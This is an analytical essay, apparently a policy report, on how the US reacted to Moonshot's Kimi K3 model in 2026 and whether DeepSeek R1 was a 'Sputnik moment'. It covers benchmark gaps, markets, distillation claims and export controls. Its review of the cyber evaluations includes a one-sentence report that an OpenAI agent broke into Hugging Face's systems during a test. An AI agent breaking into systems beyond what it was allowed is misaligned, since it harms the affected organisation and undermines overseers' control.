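The most quoted verdict was Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*. The article opened by declaring that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Its evidence was that K3 had beaten every American model in blind comparisons of web-page coding, and had finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking at a 40 per cent lower price. But Fable 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June, so K3's lead over Opus 4.8 is evidence that China's lag was short, but not that it had ended. The article also mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on stronger systems. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

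Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead over China in AI models had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce). But he told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

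K3 surprised many people in Washington and Silicon Valley, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in a podcast, *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026). It should have surprised them less than R1 did. Moonshot was already known, because CAISI had tested its Kimi K2 Thinking model the previous November and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If that score is right, anyone who had extended the trend to July would have expected a model about this good.

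### Share prices in July 2026

Investors took a week to react to R1 but reacted to K3 at once. The table compares Taboga's figures for R1 with those for K3, which run from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
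| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |

The American indices fell almost equally, but this time the heaviest losses were among Moonshot's Chinese rivals. Taboga's explanation is that R1 had seemed to show how many chips AI needs, while K3 showed that one more company could sell a model near the frontier. A new competitor hurts companies with little to sell except a similar model. Zhipu had just lost its place as the maker of the best open-weight model. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses outside AI, fell by only 0.7 and 1.3 per cent.

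The explanation is plausible for Zhipu and MiniMax, whose losses are too large to attribute to a bad week for the market. K3's effect on the American losses is harder to determine, because companies were reporting earnings, investors were already marking down semiconductor shares, and fighting had flared up again in the war between the United States and Iran. A TechTimes headline that Taboga cites nevertheless blamed K3 for a $3.3 trillion loss in chip stocks. The fall in Meta's shares suggests a general retreat from technology companies, since Meta had gained in 2025 when investors expected cheaper AI.

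Moonshot did not claim that K3 was unusually cheap to train, so Nvidia's smaller loss does not show whether investors had learned from R1 that cheaper models do not reduce demand for chips.

Moonshot's own shortage of computing capacity was a better guide to the demand for chips. Within days of the release, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model (Krywko 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). This fits Yasir Atalan's prediction that chip controls would mainly limit how many people Chinese companies could serve.

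### Official tests after a week

CAISI published its first tests of R1 eight months after the model came out. For K3, it worked with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, and they published preliminary results on 23 July, before the model's weights were due to be released. The AI Action Plan of 2025 had made such tests part of CAISI's job. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 "significantly below" the leading models at cyberattacks, but better than GLM-5.2.

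On 41 tasks based on real software flaws, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome on an average of 20 tasks, while K3 achieved it on none. The testers also tried the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

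These results could not settle whether China had erased the American lead, because they covered only cyber skills. K3 was much closer to the frontier in office work and web-page coding, and DeepSeek V4's results had been similarly uneven. The assessment also did not estimate the gap in months. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their tests, so K3's overall cyber score is based on only the 41 tasks and has a wide margin of error.

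The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. K3's single success therefore shows that it can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but provides little evidence of whether it can attack well-protected ones.

But the comparison may make K3 look less dangerous than it is. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Once the weights are public, anyone can also train the model further. In a separate study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI said it had probably underestimated open models slightly because it had not tried to maximise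 their performance.

That study put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described K3's results as fitting the same pattern. Results from the security company Irregular fit it too. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that K3 could now solve some tasks in a test that closed models first began to solve in early 2026.

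Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the joint results to proclaim American dominance in AI, as he had with the DeepSeek tests in 2025.

### The gap from July to December

Estimates of the overall gap shrank after K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Kimi K3*, in his newsletter Interconnects, that the gap had narrowed from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

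*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies one method to models from 2024 onwards. For each model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. R1 was 130 days behind and K3 was 95, which put K3 about five weeks closer to the frontier. That is a real improvement but not a collapse of the American lead. Epoch AI, using its own index, had already recorded gaps as short as four months since 2023.

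From late July, Chinese companies released mainly small, fast models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming writes that people in China began to ask whether the country's models were finished. Some concluded that Chinese developers had depended on copying and that American countermeasures had stopped them.

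Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Just before the release, the gap between the best open and closed models had been 12 points. By early December, after further American releases, the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

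In months, the gap looks steadier. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's estimate of about three months is for 3 December, and the difference is just the 29 days that had passed:

64 + 29 = 93 days

A gap measured on a fixed model grows by a day every day until a better one appears. China therefore seems to be catching up just after a Chinese release and falling behind just before one. Both of the year's changes of mood, in July and in early autumn, followed this cycle. Raschka also notes that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap between laboratories could be longer.

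### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

On 22 July, six days after the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He said the company ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. He also said it had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", in breach of American export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

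Researchers quickly objected that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. The accusation had some basis, because Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges it complained about in February to Moonshot. Those exchanges focused on coding and using software tools, and K3 turned out to be good at both. But Fable 5 had been available for only about five weeks when K3 came out. That could be long enough to improve a nearly finished model with Fable's answers, but probably not to base a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on them.

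Distillation also has a technical limit, which Taboga explains. A model that imitates another learns what to do in situations that the other model got into. If it makes a mistake of its own, it may end up in a situation for which it has no example to follow. Suppose it has a chance ε of departing from the example at each step, independently of the other steps. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is:

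1 − (1 − ε)^T

A 1 per cent chance of error at each step becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one error over 100 steps. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this problem, because the model practises recovering from its own mistakes. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's poor cyber results. But K3 came second on the long office projects, which also take many steps, so it does not seem to have had the general weakness that imitation would cause.

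Most outside observers thought distillation had helped somewhat. Lambert thought it had helped to "a relatively small degree" at most. Mowshowitz thought it had clearly contributed but was far from the full explanation, and Chan argued that the gap was too narrow for distillation alone to explain. According to She, a Moonshot manager said K3's improvement came from original design, not copying. This does not rule out some use of Claude's answers, and Taboga reports that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data. The best evidence for Moonshot's account is K3.1 Pro, which improved on K3 after American companies had made distillation harder.

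### Old arguments and a new model

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, responded to K3 the day after its release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, complaining about bans on new data centres and proposals to require government approval of models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* presents his post as a reply to Anthropic and notes that he had championed the same approach for years.

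His argument was better than the one he had made about R1. If the lead is about three months, an approval process that takes three months could use it up. But K3 is not evidence that any particular test would take that long, and the two models ahead of it were both American.

The other dispute was over whether Americans should be free to use Chinese open-weight models. The administration had considered several restrictions in 2025, according to an Axios report that Lambert quotes, including making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches and putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed organisations without a licence. The debate over a ban revived after K3, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, warned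 that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

On 24 July Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI laboratories, published an open letter defending open weights. In Taboga's summary, they argued that a blanket ban would deny American companies cheap models, reduce the pressure on domestic suppliers and slow the spread of AI. Nvidia gains from any model that people run on its chips, but some of the laboratories compete with Moonshot and might have gained from a ban, which makes their signatures more persuasive. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) added that a ban would leave everyone outside the United States free to use the models. It also noted that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, had used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that month to help defend itself against an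 OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems during a test.

In the week of K3's release, by contrast, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would keep to open-source AI and spread it around the world. Lambert thought this was the first time a senior Chinese leader had publicly taken a position on the subject. The policy was not new, but Xi's support gave American officials less reason to hope that China would soon close its models.

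### What had changed by December

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, had still not passed in August. The strongest American measures came in November and concerned chips. After issuing an emergency rule on data centres in other countries, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Moonshot was not one of them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert advanced chips, but did not say that any had done so.

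These measures may hurt Moonshot more than a ban on K3 would have. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need at least 12 if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu's next model, due in November, may slip to 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). American laboratories were also making it harder to collect their models' answers, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two pressures together as a serious threat to Chinese developers. These forecasts came within weeks of the rules, and people made similar ones about earlier chip controls.

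The November rules do not look like an overreaction to K3. For months before July, officials had worried about Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, and by November they had independent tests of K3 and its successor. They would probably have wanted to close the loophole whether the gap was three months or eight.

### Lessons learned and not learned

The clearest correction was in measurement. In January 2025 people argued about R1's cost with little evidence beyond DeepSeek's own figures, and the government had no test results. In July 2026 anyone could look up K3's rank, price and running cost the day after its release, and the official tests followed six days later. But the official tests came too late to prevent the alarm. Investors had already sold, Axios had published its headline, and Kratsios had made his accusation the day before. The government also tested the subject that worried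 its security officials, and left private testers and newsletter writers to judge how far behind China was overall, which was the question in the headlines.

Commentators again mistook one strong release for a change in the trend, and some in China made the opposite mistake two months later. Officials again announced conclusions about copying before showing their evidence. Sacks, Ball and Nvidia all used K3 to argue for policies that they or their employers already favoured.

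K3 was also easier to react to calmly than R1. It came from a company CAISI already knew, came with no startling claim about cost, and arrived after many Americans had spent eighteen months getting used to good Chinese models. Where the response was calmer, these differences may explain it as much as anything people learned from DeepSeek.

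## How well does the comparison between Sputnik and R1 hold?

R1 resembled Sputnik mainly in its effect on Americans who had assumed their country was comfortably ahead. The achievements had little in common. The Soviet state put the first satellite into orbit on a secret military rocket, while a private Chinese company nearly matched an existing American product and published the result. Outsiders could therefore test R1 within days, but they could not learn from the tests how many chips China had or how widely people there used AI.

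### Arguments over the label

The American columnist Fareed Zakaria wrote in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that R1 was in some ways "a much bigger deal than Sputnik". In 1957, he wrote, two national space programmes were competing, and few people thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. DeepSeek was a private company that had succeeded cheaply in what he saw as the most important technology of the future, despite years of American chip controls. Zakaria admitted that nobody knew exactly what the model had cost or whether the Chinese government had helped.

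His contrast understates how much Americans read into Sputnik. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) that scholars and officials came to see the Soviet Union as a "rising technological juggernaut". They were generalising from a few spectacular successes, and one company's model is no better as evidence about the Chinese economy.

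In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), Alex Rampell also thought the analogy probably understated R1. Rampell is an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded. He pointed out that an exploded rocket takes a year to replace, whereas software can reach billions of phones at once, and that AI could do almost any kind of work. But these are reasons to think AI matters more than rockets, and they apply equally to o1, which OpenAI released before R1.

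Huw Roberts, who wrote RUSI's commentary, saw few meaningful parallels. He reserved the term "Sputnik moment" for a rival overtaking the United States, which R1 had not done. American companies could also copy DeepSeek's published methods and apply them with more compute, whereas no American could have copied the R-7 rocket that way. Roberts and Andreessen disagree partly over what the term means. R1 was a Sputnik moment if the term only requires people to believe that they have fallen behind.

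The British writer Kenan Malik (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. He thought R1 had changed the economics of AI without advancing the technology. He cited an audit by NewsGuard, which rates news websites, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30 per cent of the time and gave no answer to 53 per cent of questions. The figures for ten leading chatbots were 40 and 22 per cent. Of the questions they answered, DeepSeek got about 64 per cent wrong and the others about 51 per cent. This fits Malik's view of the technology, though questions about the news don't test the mathematics and programming that R1 was good at.

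Malik also suspected that people would have praised the same model without panicking if it had come from an American university. There is some evidence for this, because Google had released a cheap reasoning model a month before R1, and it attracted almost no attention. But Google kept the model's weights private and was already known to be rich, so nationality was not the only difference.

The New Statesman (2025) linked the alarm to an old American fear that cheap socialist products would beat over-engineered capitalist ones. It cited the popular but false story that NASA spent a fortune on a space pen while Soviet crews used pencils. This fear fits the reaction to R1's price, although R1's developer was funded by a hedge fund and is therefore a poor example of socialism. Sputnik frightened people because it was heavy, so the fear does not fit the reaction to it.

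Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reports that Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, called R1 "a Buran moment", after the Soviet copy of the American space shuttle. Buran fits the order of events better than Sputnik does, since Buran and R1 both followed an American version. But Buran flew seven years after the shuttle and made only one flight, without a crew. R1 followed OpenAI's preview by four months, and Chinese companies have kept releasing models that trail the best American ones by months.

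Chinese state media were at first fairly relaxed about the "Sputnik moment" label. In February 2025 China Daily wrote that it "may not inherently carry malice" and blamed a Western taste for drama. In June 2026 *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset* (Shao, 2026), a column for Xinhua, called it a sign of zero-sum thinking that harmed both countries. On 13 July, three days before Kimi K3, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the Cold War frame altogether. It argued that Sputnik came from a military contest in which each side kept its technology to itself, while DeepSeek's work expressed an ancient Chinese tradition of sharing benefits with everyone.

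The contrast between secrecy and openness is fair, but DeepSeek was publishing its models before the government took much interest in the company. The article's list of Chinese breakthroughs also includes hypersonic systems, which are best known for their use in weapons. According to Liu and Widder, Xinhua had earlier celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that put China in the lead, so Chinese state media were evidently willing to talk about a race when China seemed to be winning.

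### The two events side by side

| | Sputnik 1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A state design bureau | A private company funded by a hedge fund |
| Achievement | First artificial satellite | Close match for a recent American model |
| What outsiders could examine | The orbit and radio signals, but not the rocket | The weights and the method, but not the training data |
| Main American fear | Nuclear attack | Lost sales, share value and technological lead |
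| Evidence of the rival's wider strength | Photographs of missile sites | Tests of models, counts of chips and surveys of use |

The Soviet government approved, paid for and controlled Sputnik, so the launch was direct evidence of what that government could organise. R1 is better evidence of China's supply of good engineers. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes a company that hired new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities and let them largely choose their own tasks. The institute also thought DeepSeek's success might be a sign of a new joint effort by companies and the state, and Beijing has since adopted open weights as national policy. Still, Chinese officials could not have ordered R1 the way Soviet officials ordered a satellite. In the United States, the leading laboratories were already private and rich, which may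 be one reason Congress created no equivalent of NASA.

The United States was behind in 1957 and ahead in 2025, by almost the same number of days. Explorer 1 reached orbit 119 days after Sputnik 1, and by Raschka's measure, R1 came 130 days after the first public model with the same score. People who called both events proof that the United States was falling behind were using the phrase in two senses, since R1 showed only that the American lead was shorter than many had thought.

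The military comparison is weaker still. A country that could launch a satellite was close to being able to launch a warhead. AI has military uses, but a high score in a mathematics contest does not bring a country similarly close to being able to destroy a city. The largest losses from R1 in its first week were financial, and fell on Nvidia's shareholders.

Intelligence officials may also have been less prepared for R1 than well-informed outsiders were, which would reverse the situation in 1957. The CIA had forecast a Soviet satellite for that year. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford University, said in a Hoover Institution conversation that R1 surprised markets and the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. If she is right, the agency missed something it could have read about in free public sources. She did not explain how she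 knew about the CIA, whose own assessments remain secret.

### What outsiders could count or test

In 1957 Americans could calculate the Soviet rocket's minimum power from Sputnik's orbit and weight. They could not tell how many such rockets existed until they had photographs from Corona satellites in 1961.

Anyone who had the hardware could examine R1 itself, and independent scores for K3 came out within a day. But quick tests do not guarantee agreement. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead in model performance below three percentage points. Two weeks later, CAISI put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind. Both estimates can be right, because they came from different tests and a few points near the top of a scale can take months to gain.

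Testing a published model also establishes only a minimum for its developer's ability, much as Sputnik did for Soviet rocketry, because the developer may have kept better models back. When R1 came out, OpenAI had already shown results from o3, then unreleased, and Chinese companies can hold models back too. If Beijing restricts foreign access to China's most advanced models, as it has reportedly considered, the models still available abroad will become a poorer guide to what Chinese laboratories can do.

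In this comparison, a model is like a missile's design, and the chips that run it are like the launchers. No one can tell from one good design how much a country can do with it. That also requires knowing how many chips the country has, and chips are harder to see than missiles. Estimates of DeepSeek's stock in early 2025 ranged from about 13,000 chips to more than 60,000.

In August 1960, even the lowest American forecast of Soviet missiles was far too high. The number of chips available to Chinese AI companies could also lie outside the range of expert estimates. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how many chips are inside, and a company can rent chips in another country. Roberts adds that restrictions on reporting have made it increasingly difficult to follow China's progress in making its own chips.

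How much people use AI is the hardest thing to establish. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys, and their results all differ.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI, in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
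| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The last survey puts Americans well ahead in AI use per person, but it implies about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. As The Wire China points out, open weights make users harder to count, because people can download and adapt a model without its developer knowing. National totals also don't separate domestic models from foreign ones. Airbnb runs its customer service partly on Alibaba's Qwen, a use that counts as American even though the model is Chinese.

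### Does being first matter?

If Ding is right, these uncertain figures matter more than the ranking of models. He argues that a country's long-term power depends less on inventing a technology than on diffusion, his term for spreading it through the economy. An invention makes a country much richer only when ordinary businesses use it, and wealth eventually pays for military strength. In an interview partly reprinted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he cites electricity, which raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo because other inventions had to come first.

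His warning example is the Soviet Union. By 1970 it was spending a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. But a comparison of nine areas of technology found that it did best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them across the economy. In 1969 the CIA concluded that no major Soviet industry had technology that was, on average, as good as that of the United States or Western Europe.

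This explains well why Sputnik misled people about the Soviet future. It is less convincing as a complete account of the decline, since central planning damaged Soviet industry in many ways and slow adoption may have been one symptom. It also has little bearing on Eisenhower's main worry, because a missile can destroy a city even if the country that launches it has backward factories.

Ding applied the argument to China before R1. He reported in 2024 that China ranked eighty-third in an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. By his measure, China had 29 universities able to train average AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. That December, in an interview for EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he said China was still very much a "fast follower" in AI. R1, released a month later, was consistent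 with that view because it followed o1.

But R1 may have weakened Ding's forecast that China would be slow to use AI. Open weights let a hospital or factory install a good model without training one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that this is already making AI cheap to use in Chinese factories, logistics and robotics. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were trying to spread AI through many industries rather than build human-level AI. They may not succeed, though, and open weights help American businesses too. By Ding's argument, a Chinese invention could strengthen the United States if Americans made better use of it.

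Many people assume the opposite of what Ding found. The Diplomat quotes a common saying that Americans go from zero to one and the Chinese from one to 100, meaning that China is better at applying inventions. The evidence is mixed. China had more than two million factory robots in 2024, over five times as many as the United States, but it has about four times as many people. American businesses are well ahead in cloud computing, which makes it easier to install and update AI. If China pulled ahead in using AI, Roberts thinks Americans would realise it slowly, through widening differences in productivity, without an event like Sputnik's launch to alarm them.

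Ding's opponents think history is a poor guide here. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he says they see the competition as a sprint to build artificial general intelligence first. If the winner gained a permanent lead or a decisive military advantage, as they expect, a few months could matter enormously and slow diffusion would not save the loser. Sputnik and R1 cannot settle this, because neither gave anyone a lead of that kind. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will turn out to be like electricity.

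### Spending for prestige

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon argue that a leading state might spend heavily on technology that does little for its economy or army because it wants other states to accept its leadership. Such states, they say, will pay for achievements that the world treats as signs of leadership, especially when a rival has put their standing in doubt. They find the same behaviour in fifteenth-century China, where the Yongle emperor, who had seized the throne from his nephew, sent enormous fleets around the Indian Ocean to persuade foreign rulers to acknowledge him. The voyages ended within about a decade of his death.

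The Moon programme fits this argument closely. In polls in October 1961, six months after Gagarin's flight, 78 per cent of Britons said the Soviet Union led in space and 7 per cent said the United States did. In France the figures were 80 and 2 per cent. American budget officials grouped NASA with defence and diplomacy rather than with the civilian agencies. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that only beating the Soviet Union could justify such costs. He contrasted the programme with a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford, supposedly the best in the world, which "nobody knows anything about".

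The argument fits the first response to Sputnik less well. Rockets for early satellites were also useful as missiles, and Eisenhower tried to avoid a race for prestige. Apollo needed far more powerful rockets than any plausible weapon did, so its motive is easier to identify.

After R1, the US government funded nothing comparable to the Moon landings. Companies had planned most of their vast data centres before the alarm, and they expected to make money from them. Musgrave and Nexon's argument can accommodate this, since R1 cast much less doubt on American leadership in AI than Gagarin's flight had cast on American leadership in space. But because the argument can fit either outcome, it needs a way to determine in advance how much doubt is enough to prompt such a project.

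Prestige is easier to see on the Chinese side. State media used DeepSeek's name as a label for national success, and People's Daily Online presented Chinese AI as a gift to poorer countries, where Washington and Moscow had once competed for admiration. This publicity cost the government very little, because DeepSeek had already paid for the model. Open models also attract customers, so it is hard to tell how much of Beijing's support for them is for prestige and how much is for trade.

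### Who gains from the comparison

Rampell cited R1 to argue for light regulation and open-source AI, both of which would help the kind of start-ups his firm invests in. He also claimed that Biden had tried to bar open-source AI, although Biden's Commerce Department had advised against restricting open weights. OpenAI, which had little to gain from a free competitor, also cited R1 when it asked for protection from state laws.

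Other Americans wanted the government to do more. A contributor to The Hill called for a swift national response and cited Sputnik's effect on education, research and the Apollo programme, although the decision to go to the Moon came more than three years after the launch. Universities and laboratories would benefit if Congress took that advice. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Eric Schmidt and several research organisations, including RAND, among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race with China. But RAND also published Ding's paper calling it the wrong race, so an organisation on such a list does not always promote a single view.

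Playing R1 down could be just as convenient. Mayne's comparison of R1 with Buran flattered his former employer. Analysts at the financial firm Wedbush said that China could not come close to matching American AI infrastructure, which was reassuring for owners of American technology shares.

In China, Shao called for abandoning the Sputnik mindset and pointed out that Chinese electronics and clean-energy products need American buyers. If the US government were less fearful, it might also allow more chip sales to China. The left-wing American outlet People's World embraced the comparison in *Is DeepSeek China's Sputnik moment?* because it saw R1 as a possible symbol of declining American dominance.

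Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps create the evidence used to support it. American export rules led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials then cited that success as a reason for stricter rules. This accurately describes the argument in Washington, but the export controls began in 2022, more than two years before anyone compared R1 with Sputnik.
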